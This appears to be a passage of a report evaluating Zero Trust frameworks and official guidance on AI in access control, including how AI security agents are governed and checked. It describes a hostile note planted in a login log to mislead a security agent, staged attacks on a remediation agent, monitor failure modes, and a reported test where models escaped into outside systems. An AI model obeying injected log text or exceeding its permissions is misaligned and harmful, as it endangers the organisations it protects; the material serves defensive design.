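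The delay may be easier to fix. The test machine had no graphics processor and handled at most 0.61 requests a minute. At that rate, one day's 10 million requests would take about 31 years. Better hardware would help a lot, but the system would have to run tens of thousands of times faster to match the rules. The ten-minute interval between checks is also too long for an intrusion that steals data within minutes.

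Auditability is the most promising part. The log contains each agent's reasons, the score and the identifiers of the retrieved rules, so an investigator can read the stated reasons for refusing a drone. But a model's written explanation may not be the real cause of its answer. In a separate test, the search ranked the right rule first for six of seven questions and second for the other, though it had only seven rules to choose from. A fixed rule gives the same result when an investigator reruns a request, but Roy and colleagues did not measure whether their system does so across their dataset. The system allowed one legitimate request all 90 times they ran it, which is some evidence of stability on an easy case.

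Because the scoring formula is a weighted average, high scores can outweigh a low one. If the device-health agent in the first example had given a trust score of only 0.3, *T* would have been 0.8515 and the drone would still have got access. The weights also depend on each model's self-reported confidence. Canale found that every specially trained model in the triage tests gave 0.9 confidence for every answer, which made the number useless.

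False refusals also do harm, because the system responds to a refusal by revoking the certificate and isolating the session. At the error rate in the test, about 6% of legitimate requests could end with a working drone cut off from its network. Asking for further proof instead would do much less damage.

Roy and colleagues say that a compromised agent can block access but can never grant it alone. This is true only if another agent would notice the problem that the compromised one ignores. In the copied-certificate test, only the identity agent objected, so if it had falsely approved the request, no agent would have refused. The agents also share a model, so an input that misleads one may mislead the others. The study includes no attempts to manipulate the agents.

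### Dividing the work between AI and fixed rules

Fixed rules are faster and more predictable for conditions that an organisation can write down, such as a valid certificate, a payment limit or a ban on paying an account that changed today. None of these results gives a reason to replace them. Language models can help to write the rules if software tests the drafts and a person compares them with the original intent. Statistical scoring helps to decide which of many weak signals deserve attention, particularly when combined with rules. A language model can reduce the remaining false alarms as long as it cannot close the most serious alerts.

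The case for using a model's judgement is better when no written rule covers a request. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' and people's decisions about whether to give phone apps access to things like the camera or contacts. The models matched the majority decision in up to 86% of cases. When a model and a user disagreed, the user preferred the model's choice on reflection 49% of the time. But agreement with some individuals was as low as 27%, and the study assumed that apps would not try to trick the model.

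Groschupp and colleagues suggest leaving decisions to the user when the model is uncertain. They estimate certainty from the probabilities the model assigns to its possible answers, which is probably more reliable than asking the model how sure it is. A company could use this approach for unusual, low-stakes requests, such as a colleague's request to see a project folder, and keep payments and administrator rights under fixed rules.

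Containment is the hardest task to assign, because the attacks that CISA describes leave little time for review and most alarms are false. The company can decide in advance what action an alarm triggers, based on how much harm a mistake would do. The detector from the base-rate example raises about 101 false alarms for each true one. If each alarm pauses a session for five minutes, the company loses about eight hours of work for every malicious request it stops, which may be acceptable. If each alarm takes the payroll system offline for an hour, false alarms would shut down payroll about 101 times for every malicious request stopped, so that action needs much stronger evidence or a person's approval.

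## Governing the AI that enforces the policy

An AI system that helps decide who gets access also has access itself. It has to read logs to sort alerts, and it needs permission to suspend accounts or disconnect machines to contain an intrusion. Few employees have permissions that powerful, so the system's own requests need checking while it helps check everyone else's. Test 3 covers this case.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose et al., SP 800-207, 2020) has a short section on AI and other software agents that manage security. Organisations were already using these agents, which deal directly with the policy engine and policy administrator, sometimes in place of a human administrator. How they should prove their identity was "an open issue", according to the paper. It considers wrong decisions the biggest risk, whether the agent mistakes harmless actions for attacks or attacks for normal activity,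 and recommends regular retuning. It also warns that an attacker might trick an agent into doing something the attacker isn't authorised to do. Agents may face weaker login checks than people, such as an API key where a human administrator needs a second factor, and an attacker who steals the key can impersonate the agent.

Short-lived certificates now deal with much of the identity problem, but they don't help when an attacker deceives the genuine agent. Rose and colleagues set no rule for what such an agent may decide or change.

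The architecture also leaves attackers a route to the policy engine. It separates the control plane, the network on which the decision and enforcement components communicate, from the data plane, which carries ordinary work, so ordinary machines can't send messages straight to the policy engine. But the engine takes in activity logs, and outsiders write parts of those logs. A login page, for example, may record whatever anyone types into the username box. If the engine uses a language model, the model may follow that text as an instruction, whereas a fixed rule can only count or compare it.

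### A security agent reads a hostile log

Suppose an intruder has stolen an HR employee's login and is copying 50 staff records a minute. The company's security agent, which is built on a language model, reads the logs and detects the copying after one minute. A human analyst looks at the agent's output an hour later. But the intruder has also typed a note into the username box of the public login page, claiming that the security team has approved the HR export and that the real attacker is using the payroll administrator's account.

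| What the agent may do | Time until it can stop the theft | Records lost if it ignores the note | Harm if it believes the note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommend | 61 minutes, when the analyst acts | 3,050 | The analyst may close the alert |
| Suspend an account once, for 15 minutes | 1 minute | 2,300 | The theft continues, and payroll loses its administrator for 15 minutes |
| Suspend repeatedly | 1 minute | 200 | The same, for as long as the notes keep coming |
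| Change policy | 1 minute | 50 | The theft becomes permitted until somebody audits the rules |

An agent that can only recommend is slow and can still do harm. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) found in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that text an attacker writes into logs can sway a model's summaries and advice, which could delay containment even if the model can't act.

A single suspension does little here because it ends at minute 16 and the analyst doesn't arrive until minute 61. The intruder copies records for the 45 minutes in between. If the analyst arrived during the 15-minute suspension, the loss would stay at 50 records. Repeated suspensions make up for a slow analyst, but they also let an attacker lock an innocent person out all day by continuing to write notes.

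Letting the agent change policy saves at most another 150 records, because the agent could then block bulk exports outright. But if it accepts the note as true, it may exempt the stolen account from the usual limits. That exception doesn't expire, and the decision point will apply it correctly to every later request, just as the payment system relied on the supplier register after the payment agent had edited it. The agent could also remove its own 15-minute limit, so permission to change policy effectively includes every other permission.

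Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built an agent much like this one, described in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*. Its model reads the incident and a log extract. It can't write commands, only choose an action from a fixed list (block an address, stop a process, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user, or run a prepared script) and name a target. Ordinary software checks the choice and the target's format, then fills in a command template.

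Three staged attacks produced 54 alerts. The agent proposed 41 actions, each 19 to 58 seconds after its alert. All 36 proposals in a password-guessing attack were right, including one for an alert that contained injected instructions. In the second attack, the agent's proposal named the wrong target, and the format check would have rejected it. In the third, which is closest to the HR example, the intruder used a valid account. The agent never proposed disabling that account, but proposed four times to block the intruder's address, which an intruder can often change.

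Koutidis and colleagues count this as contained because blocking an address is on the list. The list limited the kind of harm possible, but a wrong choice from it can still pass every check. The staged attacks also couldn't test how much harm such a choice would do, because every action needed manual approval and none went ahead. The list also includes deleting a file, which nobody can undo without a backup.

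### Limits on the agent

No agent should be able to alter its own privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this for agents in general, and want operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. The ban has to cover indirect routes. If the security agent can add members to a group that may edit policy, it can raise its own privileges without touching its own account. *Trident* includes a proof that an agent's authority stays within a root policy whatever an attacker writes, assuming, among other things, that the root policy is fixed and the channel for human approval is trustworthy.

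Fixed rules should also limit what the model may decide. The company could allow suspensions of at most 15 minutes, no more than 20 an hour, and none for the accounts that payroll and incident responders depend on. Without the hourly limit, the model could cause an outage by suspending every employee at once. Koutidis and colleagues similarly cap the number of actions in each cycle and make the agent wait before repeating one against the same target. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) predicts that agents will gain authority through many narrow permissions of this kind, not one broad one.

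A person should approve any change that can't be reversed before it is made. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a security agent that may take only reversible actions on its own, such as ending a session, and must write a script to undo each one. The agent first tests containment measures on a simulated copy of the network, to avoid mistakes like cutting off the only server that lets other machines find one another. The undo script is useful, but a misled agent may write a faulty one, so it would be safer for ordinary software to save the previous state.

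Reversibility also depends partly on time. Restoring the payroll administrator's account takes a second, but that doesn't pay the salaries that missed the bank's deadline. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, counts an action as reversible only if the organisation can tolerate the time it takes to reverse it. When an action needs approval, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties the approval to one exact action and lets it expire, so an agent approved to suspend one account can't use that approval to suspend another.

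The agent must be able to read logs but not edit them, because a hostile note in a log could persuade the agent to delete that note. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend holding any request to delete records until a person has reviewed it. Separate software should record what the agent did and which log lines it had read, so an investigator can find the text that misled it.

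### When the AI component fails

Rose and colleagues warn that an entire organisation could stop functioning if its policy engine or policy administrator becomes unreachable. A language model that has to respond before every decision would add another way for this to happen. When the model doesn't answer, the fixed rules should decide alone, and the most sensitive resources should require a second login factor or a person's approval until the model is available again.

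An attacker may deliberately make the agent fail, for instance by flooding the logs. The fallback therefore shouldn't be looser than normal operation, but refusing every request would give the attacker an outage. Existing suspensions should expire on a timer outside the agent, and fixed severity rules should set the order in which analysts receive new alerts.

An agent that keeps running but gives bad answers is harder to notice. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* proposes a circuit breaker that hands the incident to a person after repeated failed repairs or policy denials. For the security agent, a similar warning sign would be a run of suspensions that analysts reverse. Analysts also need to be able to take over. Ghanem points out that reliable automation leaves people out of practice for the rare occasions when they have to step in, and recommends that they regularly work without it.

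### The Australian advice

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, published in May 2026, directly addresses AI in this role. It recommends that a person approve high-impact or state-changing actions, and that autonomous actions be narrow, preapproved and reversible. It also advises safeguards against prompt injection when AI systems read logs, and tests of how the defence would continue if AI tools failed or an attacker took control of them.

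The advice on approval and the advice on autonomous actions conflict slightly for the security agent. Suspending an account changes a system's state, so a person should approve it. But a 15-minute suspension is also narrow and reversible, so the agent could do it alone. The Directorate also expects AI to run response plans "at machine speed" while people keep the high-impact decisions. The most sensible reading is therefore that approving a type of action in advance counts as approval, but an assessor would want this stated explicitly.

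The Directorate names oversight fatigue as a risk but gives no specific remedy, although it suggests asking vendors how they prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. This gap is significant because so much depends on human approval. Ghanem cites research showing that complacency affects experts as well as novices and persists despite training. He recommends having reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's, planting test cases, and having an accountable person set limits for urgent decisions once, in advance, instead of approving each action.

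Planted cases also measure how often reviewers miss bad requests. If a company adds 100 bad requests to the queue and reviewers approve 40, they are stopping only 60%. Shortening the queue would probably help more than telling reviewers to concentrate.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued a notice about a test in which OpenAI's models were supposed to solve a cyber benchmark. To find the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted, reached the internet, and got into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had intentionally left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity. The Directorate still thinks agents could greatly strengthen cyber defence. It advises organisations to start with low-risk uses, extend autonomy only as confidence grows, and keep the ability to stop an agent and undo its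 actions. It again relies on human approval for high-impact actions, but this time it does not mention fatigue.

### Who checks the checker?

One could object that using AI to enforce policy only moves the problem. An AI system that monitors users must itself be monitored, and so must whatever monitors it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, for example, suggest adding a second agent that checks new tasks against policy.

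A second model may make the same mistake, because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, it still receives text that the agent controls. Ghanem gives a formula for one model that writes software and another that reviews it, and it also fits the security agent. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the agent makes a mistake on input *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. If the two are independent for any given input, the overall chance that a mistake gets through is

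*P* = E[*b*] E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

where E is the average over all inputs. The covariance is positive when the same inputs tend to be hard for both.

Suppose 2% of hostile notes fool every model, and each of the remaining notes has an 8% chance of fooling any one model. Then 9.8% of the notes fool a single agent. If the agent's failures and the checker's were unrelated, only about 1% would fool both, but in this example 2.6% do. A third model reduces this to 2.05%, and adding more models can't bring it below 2%. The regress of checkers therefore needn't be endless, since extra ones soon add almost nothing, but an attacker can still look for the notes that fool every model.

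A small component with fixed rules avoids this weakness because it doesn't read the note at all. Security engineers call it a reference monitor. According to *Kairos*, it must be tamper-proof, always invoked and small enough to validate. For the security agent it might need only these rules:

```
if action == "suspend"
   and minutes <= 15
   and account not in protected_accounts
   and suspensions_this_hour < 20:
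       allow
else:
       ask a person
```

A person can read and test the monitor's rules, so no further AI system has to check its decisions about whether an action is permitted. The monitor can't determine whether an account deserved suspension, but it limits the harm a wrong suspension decision can do.

It still has to trust a good deal:

- The rules have to be right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that the policy captures what people intended. If nobody put the payroll administrator on the protected list, the monitor will allow the suspension.
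- Every action has to go through the monitor. An agent that also holds an administrator's key to the identity system can suspend accounts without it.
- An action must have no protected effects beyond those the monitor checked, a condition that *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) states formally. If the nightly backup runs under the suspended account, the backup stops too, and none of the four rules considers that.
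- The machine underneath has to work correctly. *Kairos* trusts the host and the isolation layer around the agent. Even a mathematical proof about the monitor would depend, as Ghanem says of such proofs generally, on the specification, the compiler and the hardware. The models in OpenAI's test escaped through a flaw in software at this level.

The policy decision point has always held this position in Zero Trust. Rose and colleagues ask for careful configuration and monitoring, with an auditable log of every configuration change, but they don't call for a second decision point to check the first. The regress objection therefore applies to any access control system, with or without AI, and in practice the chain of oversight ends with people. Ghanem would have them own the specification, answer for the results and keep the power to stop the system, none of which requires them to approve each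 suspension.

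## Government and standards-body guidance

The same few agencies publish most of the official advice on Zero Trust and on AI security, but in separate documents. NIST wrote its Zero Trust architecture in 2020, before AI agents were in common use. The newer documents on AI recommend Zero Trust, usually as one good practice among dozens. Two go further. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for a new access decision on every request an agent makes, and NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile covers both securing AI and using AI for security.

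Nearly all of this advice is voluntary. Much of NIST's is unfinished, so a document that fails a test now might pass in its next draft.

US agencies are also replacing "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in names. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), last revised on 30 September 2026, is the agency's renamed topic page on AI. The Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, although the only published draft keeps the old title.

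### Zero Trust guidance

SP 800-207 does better on the five tests than its age would suggest, mainly because it uses the same vocabulary for people and software. It fails tests 3, 4 and 5 because it sets no rule for AI that helps run the system, does not address how a document can affect the program that reads it, and presents its tenets only as an ideal.

NIST has since published SP 800-207A (September 2023), which applies the model to applications made up of many small services spread over several clouds, and SP 1800-35 (2025), the implementation guide with 19 example systems. According to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), the guide also maps Zero Trust concepts to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and could be a foundation for applying Zero Trust to AI. But in the same essay, written for a May 2026 working session, NIST asks how implementing Zero Trust might differ for AI agents, which suggests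 that its existing documents don't answer the question.

CISA released version 2.0 of its maturity model in April 2023. The model evidently still had no pillar for AI in August 2026, when kmithilesh proposed one. The US defence department's 2022 list of Zero Trust activities does include AI, but as a tool. Its advanced activities include AI-enabled network access and AI-enabled dynamic access control. The US National Security Agency (NSA) began publishing guidelines on implementing Zero Trust in January 2026, and CISA followed in April with a guide for industrial systems.

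### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

Six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including the Australian Signals Directorate, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. The guidance is final but not binding. It mainly covers agents built on language models and sorts the risks into five groups. The right-hand column below is not part of the guidance.

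| Risk group | Example from the guidance | What access control can do about it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privilege | A calendar bot can read everyone's meetings, not only its user's | Prevent it, with narrower permissions |
| Design and configuration | An outdated list of allowed resources lets an agent reach more than anyone intended | Prevent much of it, if somebody keeps the rules current |
| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid reboots | Block the action, if somebody foresaw it |
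| Structural | One agent invents a result and the others accept it as true | Limit how far the damage spreads |
| Accountability | Identical prompts lead to different actions | Show which agent acted, but not why |

Zero Trust suits the first two groups well. The others can arise even when every agent has exactly the access it should.

In the agencies' structural scenario, planning, retrieval and execution agents hand an unclear task back and forth until they strain the system's resources. Some steps fail, and the agents fill the gaps with invented results. One agent then picks a malicious tool, whose output contains instructions that take over another agent and expose sensitive documents. A decision point that looks at each request separately could approve every step. The agencies say that analysing components one at a time is insufficient for agents, and recommend safety engineering methods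 that examine how the parts interact.

#### A decision for each request

The guidance calls for organisations to verify identity and authorisation while the agent is running, with "a centralised policy decision point for each request". This is stricter than SP 800-207, under whose third tenet access is granted per session. If the payment agent reads an email, looks up a contract and makes a payment for each of 200 invoices a day, the decision point has to make 600 decisions a day. Per-session access could need as few as three, one for each service the agent opens in the morning.

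The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners ask for a decision on each action but don't say whether an action is the same as a request. The two often differ. For example, an agent can send one request to run a script that changes a thousand files. The agencies also warn that tools may operate outside the area that the system monitors. In SP 800-207's terms, whatever the tool does after the check happens in the implicit trust zone. Checking each request therefore protects much less if the agent has a tool that runs arbitrary scripts than if each tool does one small thing.

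The agencies tell organisations to harmonise their controls for agents with SP 800-207, and list Zero Trust among the frameworks to use before deploying any agent. They mention a decision point but no enforcement point, and don't specify which of SP 800-207's components would hold the registry of agents or check their credentials. Engineers could probably work this out, but they might reach different answers.

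The agencies make a good case for a shared framework. They argue that AI systems are IT systems, which run on the same networks and face many of the same threats, so organisations should manage AI security within their existing frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They also concede that governance designed for people doesn't always work for AI agents. Both points seem right, and together they imply that people working on AI should use the existing frameworks, but that those frameworks need new rules for agents.

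#### AI as part of the control

The guidance's most cautious advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the payment agent, and certainly a security agent that can suspend accounts. A clear ban of that kind would pass test 3.

But the same agencies recommend just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and approval by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. The agencies also describe a phased deployment in which an agent gains access and autonomy over time. The restriction to low-risk work is better understood as a starting point, so it doesn't settle what an AI system may do inside a security control.

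The agencies also recommend AI-based controls for agents. They suggest scoring each agent's trustworthiness and lowering the score after unusual behaviour, using machine learning to filter out prohibited behaviour, and having redundant agents check one another's outputs. The score could be an input to the trust algorithm, but the agencies don't say how much weight to give it, who may change it, or how to protect the filter from the text it reads.

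The general rules cover some of this. A checking agent is still an agent, so the ban on agents changing their own privileges applies to it. But a statistical model that scores logins is not an agent and falls outside the guidance's main scope, so the guidance only partly passes test 3. It fails test 1 because all these uses of AI guard other AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give no advice here on using AI to write access policies or judge requests from people.

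#### What an assessor could check

Many of the recommendations are easy to check. An assessor can test whether agents authenticate each other's calls with certificates, log in as an agent and try to write to the logs, and confirm from the records that every delegation has an expiry time and a chain of grants. Other recommendations give an assessor nothing to measure, such as validating context to ensure that the system "correctly interprets intent".

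According to the agencies, existing evaluations of agents can be sensitive to small changes in meaning, vary by scenario and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An assessor could therefore check most of the controls around the payment agent, but would have much less basis for predicting how the agent would behave within them. The agencies advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

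### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

The Cyber AI Profile is the most likely candidate for a unified framework among the official documents, because NIST set out to cover both directions. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, describes the subject as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity". Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide it into three focus areas:

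- Secure covers the protection of AI systems, including their data, supply chains and infrastructure.
- Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own defences, and the problems that this brings.
- Thwart covers resistance to attackers who use AI.

The profile follows the structure of the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations to aim for. The framework has six functions (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover), which contain 22 categories and 106 subcategories. A subcategory is a single outcome, such as protecting data while programs are using it. For each subcategory, the profile gives advice and a proposed priority under each focus area. Priority 1 is high, 2 is moderate and 3 is "foundational", which means less urgent but still necessary.

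Four of the outcomes under Protect bear directly on access and data.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation manages identities and credentials | Priority 1. AI systems may need their own identities, and their actions should be traceable | Priority 2. AI can flag unusual logins, and AI defence agents need unique identities | Priority 1. Standard practices apply, but AI makes credentials easier to steal |
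| Permissions follow least privilege | Priority 1. AI systems may need new policies because they interact unpredictably | Priority 2. Review AI agents' privileges regularly, as for other privileged accounts | Priority 1. Maintain strong access rules against attacks such as mass password guessing |
| Data in use stay protected | Priority 1. Search by meaning is harder to control than a database query | Priority 1. Keep sensitive data out of prompts and filter outputs | Priority 3. Standard practices apply |
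| Logs support monitoring | Priority 1. Record detection thresholds and similar settings | Priority 1. AI can scan logs, but people should confirm its findings | Priority 1. Monitor continuously for new AI-enabled techniques |

The profile covers much more than login. In the row on data in use, Megas and colleagues note that an organisation can control exactly which records an ordinary database query returns, but that it's harder to predict what an AI search by meaning will share. They suggest treating a model as being as sensitive as the data it was trained on and the data it can reach, a simple rule that an access policy could apply. The draft also calls for tracking model configurations, backing up clean training data, and restricting or sandboxing agents that run code. This is enough to pass test 4, though much of the advice is brief.

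#### Rules for AI defence tools

The Defend column comes closer to passing test 3 than anything else in these official documents. Megas and colleagues would give each AI defence agent its own identity and the same security precautions as a privileged user. They recommend checking certificates and monitoring behaviour so that a malicious tool can't pose as one of the organisation's defence agents. They say response plans should include ways to disable a model's autonomy and restore a validated version. They also propose using human checks and confidence thresholds to protect defensive actions from manipulation, model drift and invented answers.

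Those thresholds may not help much if they rely on a model's self-reported confidence, which was useless in Canale's specially trained triage models. More importantly, the draft's advice on identities and permissions doesn't cover which access decisions an AI system may make alone.

The focus areas are also easier to separate than they should be. Secure applies to any type of AI system, so it ought to cover one that sorts alerts or suspends accounts. But Megas and colleagues allow an organisation to address one focus area at a time, or to remove one. A company could adopt Defend, buy a security agent and leave Secure for later. It would then have only the advice in the Defend column, where managing identities and limiting permissions are moderate priorities rather than high ones, as they are under Secure.

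Moderate priority seems too low for a system that can lock out every employee. The priorities measure how much an outcome helps with each focus area's objective, and the draft describes them as subjective proposals that organisations can adjust. Still, NIST could address this with one sentence requiring any organisation that uses Defend to apply Secure to its defensive AI.

#### Where Zero Trust would go

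Zero Trust has a small role in the parts of the draft on AI-enabled defence and access. Megas and colleagues list adapting "zero trust modeling to new threat patterns" among the uses of AI in defence. Their examples include continuous checks on user behaviour, which belong to Zero Trust, and finding vulnerabilities in source code, which has little to do with access decisions. In the row on identities, they cite SP 800-207 under Thwart but not under Secure or Defend.

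NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, some of which asked for more Zero Trust. Before the May working session, NIST considered three responses. It could leave the draft largely unchanged and refer readers to its existing Zero Trust publications, add a short section on Zero Trust principles, or add Zero Trust advice to selected subcategories. It preferred the last option because organisations would find the advice beside the outcome it supports and have less doubt about how to apply it.

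That is sensible for somebody filling in the rows one by one, but it makes test 2 harder to pass. According to slides from the session, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the preferred option would make no Zero Trust changes to the introduction. That would leave no obvious place to define subjects, resources and policy for all three focus areas. The preliminary draft doesn't define them elsewhere. Its glossary is empty, pending suggestions from readers, and Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined so that the profile won't go out of date.

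A short section of principles would have been a natural place to define the shared terms. NIST could define them at the front and still put the advice in the subcategories. The mapping in SP 1800-35 already connects Zero Trust concepts to the Cybersecurity Framework, and NIST could also extend it to cover models, retrieved documents and tools.

The essay comes closer to a common principle than the draft does. NIST proposes assuming by default that no user, device, model or automated agent is trustworthy, and validating every action or request in context. By that principle, an organisation also shouldn't trust the model that scores its access requests, and should check each score before acting on it. NIST does not draw this conclusion. Its list of Zero Trust topics covers AI agents as things to control, using identities, short-lived credentials, data provenance and monitoring.

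#### What the next draft might add

NIST proposed to cover agents much as it covers Zero Trust, by adding advice to selected subcategories. It rejected a separate section on agents because readers might find it hard to connect with the rest, and a mention in every subcategory because that would give agents too much weight.

The topics NIST put up for discussion would fill several gaps. It suggests treating all external content as untrusted, keeping developer and user instructions separate from tool output, and requiring strong checks before sensitive actions. Organisations would set permitted levels of autonomy, require human review of irreversible actions, and link each logged agent action to the request and approval behind it. In an emergency, staff should be able to quarantine an agent's identity quickly and suspend its tools.

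One of the sample revisions shows why the limits on autonomy need to apply explicitly to defence tools. In the row on identities, NIST added that AI agents can automatically ask for further proof of identity, revoke tokens, lock accounts or restrict access. NIST describes this as a high degree of autonomy but gives no limit in that row. A lockout is easy to undo if it affects one clerk for a few minutes, but not if it affects every nurse in a hospital during an emergency. The proposed governance topics could supply the limit, but only if the next draft connects them to the row on identities.

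That draft is late. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported that Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the profile "sometime this summer". In mid-November, NIST's project page still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had only the December 2025 preliminary draft.

The draft has mixed value for test 5. Most of its advice consists of samples and considerations, and for many outcomes it says only that standard practices apply. Of the considerations, an assessor can verify that each AI system has its own identity, but not that an organisation has understood the limitations of its AI. The draft also cites SP 800-53 controls for each outcome, so an assessor could start from those.

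### Control overlays and agent identities

NIST's control overlays should be much easier to check than the profile, because NIST already has a guide, SP 800-53A, to assessing the controls in SP 800-53. For example, the profile's row on permissions points to the SP 800-53 control on least privilege, and an overlay could specify how often someone must review an agent's access.

NIST's method is to identify a way of using AI, assess its security risks, find those that existing controls don't cover, and then select and adapt controls. NIST expects the controls to be largely the same as for other software, and assumes that the organisation already has a security programme and knows the control catalogue. That assumption is reasonable for a federal agency, but a small company that has just installed its first AI agent would need to do a lot of groundwork.

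As of May 2026, NIST planned a general volume on the method and one each on predictive AI, generative AI, the development of AI systems, and agents. The predictive AI volume was furthest along, but had only reached an annotated outline. The agent volume was to draw on more than 500 responses to a government request for information on agent security. Washington Technology reported that NIST expected to issue the predictive AI draft in the summer and the agent draft by early autumn, and to finish the guidance by 2027.

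As planned, the overlays cover the security of AI systems, so they fail test 1, but they could help with test 3. The volume on predictive AI would presumably apply to a model that scores behaviour, and the volume on agents to one that suspends accounts. One of the two planned cases for predictive AI involves data that the public can submit, which is similar to a detector reading login attempts. But general controls for predictive AI may not account for the damage a wrong score can do when it determines who gets access. NIST would need to address that damage in the overlay or add a separate case for AI in access control.

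The agent identity project is narrower. The concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined it earlier in 2026, and by May the project had five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can distinguish them from people
- deciding and managing what they may do
- linking an agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- recording its actions against its identity
- tracking where its prompts and input data came from, to support decisions about its actions

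The first four would put much of the payment agent's design into official guidance. NIST lists established standards for the work, including OAuth and SPIFFE, and promises detailed resources for implementing them. It also wants to share what it learns with the bodies that maintain the standards, which would be useful because current systems represent delegation inconsistently.

Tracking where input data came from is the most interesting area for a unified framework. A policy decision point could then refuse a payment because the account number came from an email, even though the agent had permission to pay. CaMeL makes decisions this way, but OAuth and SPIFFE were not designed to carry that information. The project would therefore need something beyond the identity standards, or have to settle for a log that shows the number's source only after the payment has gone through.

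The project doesn't cover the use of AI to make access decisions, and its published aims describe areas of work rather than requirements. It could supply a large part of Zero Trust for AI, but AI for Zero Trust would need another document.

### Other official documents

ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include it in their reading list, along with the British government's code of practice on AI security.

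*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision.

### Test results

The results below for NIST's overlays and identity project apply to its plans as of May 2026. "Open" means the plans don't settle the question. The results don't cover SP 800-207A, SP 1800-35, the Zero Trust documents from CISA, the NSA and the defence department, or ETSI's standard.

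The Cyber AI Profile only partly passes test 1. It gives general security advice on both securing AI and defending with AI, but says too little about how AI would take part in a Zero Trust decision. SP 800-207 passes test 2 because it can be used to describe both an AI system that requests access and one that helps decide whether to grant it, although it says little about either.

| Document | Date and status | 1. Both directions | 2. One vocabulary | 3. Rules for AI in access decisions | 4. Data, models, content and actions | 5. Checkable |
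| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SP 800-207 | August 2020, final, voluntary | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, guidance on agents | May 2026, final, voluntary | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Megas and colleagues, Cyber AI Profile | December 2025, preliminary draft, voluntary | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| NIST, control overlays | In development, voluntary | No | Open | Open | Open | Probably |
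| NIST, agent identity project | In development, voluntary | No | Partly | No | Partly | Open |

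## Frameworks from companies, industry groups and researchers

Companies and researchers use the word "unified" more freely than governments do, but they seldom mean that one set of rules covers both Zero Trust for AI and AI for Zero Trust. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance*, published in March 2026, offers a "unified journey" from strategy through assessment to implementation. Forrester's *The AEGIS Framework* combines six areas of security work in one operating model. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) joins four technical systems that protect agents. A company that adopted all three could still lack rules for the AI it uses to carry out Zero Trust, such as a model that scores employees' logins.

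### Microsoft, Forrester and the Cloud Security Alliance

Microsoft's Zero Trust for AI framework applies three established principles (verify explicitly, apply least privilege, assume breach) to everything from the intake of training data to the behaviour of finished agents.

The most detailed part is a workshop in which security, IT and business staff work through scenarios and plan their controls. It now has an AI pillar, and its pillars together include 700 controls in 116 groups. The AI pillar covers how an organisation secures agents' identities and access to AI, protects the data AI uses or produces, and monitors and governs AI. Not everyone agrees that AI should have its own pillar.

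A workshop depends on what the participants know about their systems, but Microsoft also has an assessment tool that evaluates hundreds of controls automatically, with tests based on standards from NIST, CISA and others. In March the tool covered identity, devices, data and networks, and Microsoft promised an AI pillar for the summer. The existing tests are relevant to an agent because it uses the same data and networks as other users. But the tool would need AI-specific tests to check, for instance, whether the payment agent can edit the supplier register.

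The third part is a reference architecture that shows where controls apply and how trust boundaries shift when an organisation adds AI. Microsoft published it with a set of design patterns. The pattern for indirect prompt injection combines input handling, isolated tools, identity, memory controls and monitoring, so the framework covers more than login.

Microsoft's AI pillar doesn't cover AI used for defence, although Microsoft sells such AI. On a separate page, Microsoft promotes autonomous defence as the new standard and argues that older automation reacts only after an incident has taken shape. Microsoft could connect the pillar to its defensive AI fairly easily, because an AI product that investigates alerts has an identity, permissions and untrusted inputs, all of which the pillar already covers. Microsoft's other products fit the framework closely, with Entra for identity, Intune for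 devices and Purview for data. In the workshop, Microsoft encourages customers to look for integrations between products, which probably helps a company that buys most of its security from Microsoft more than one that doesn't.

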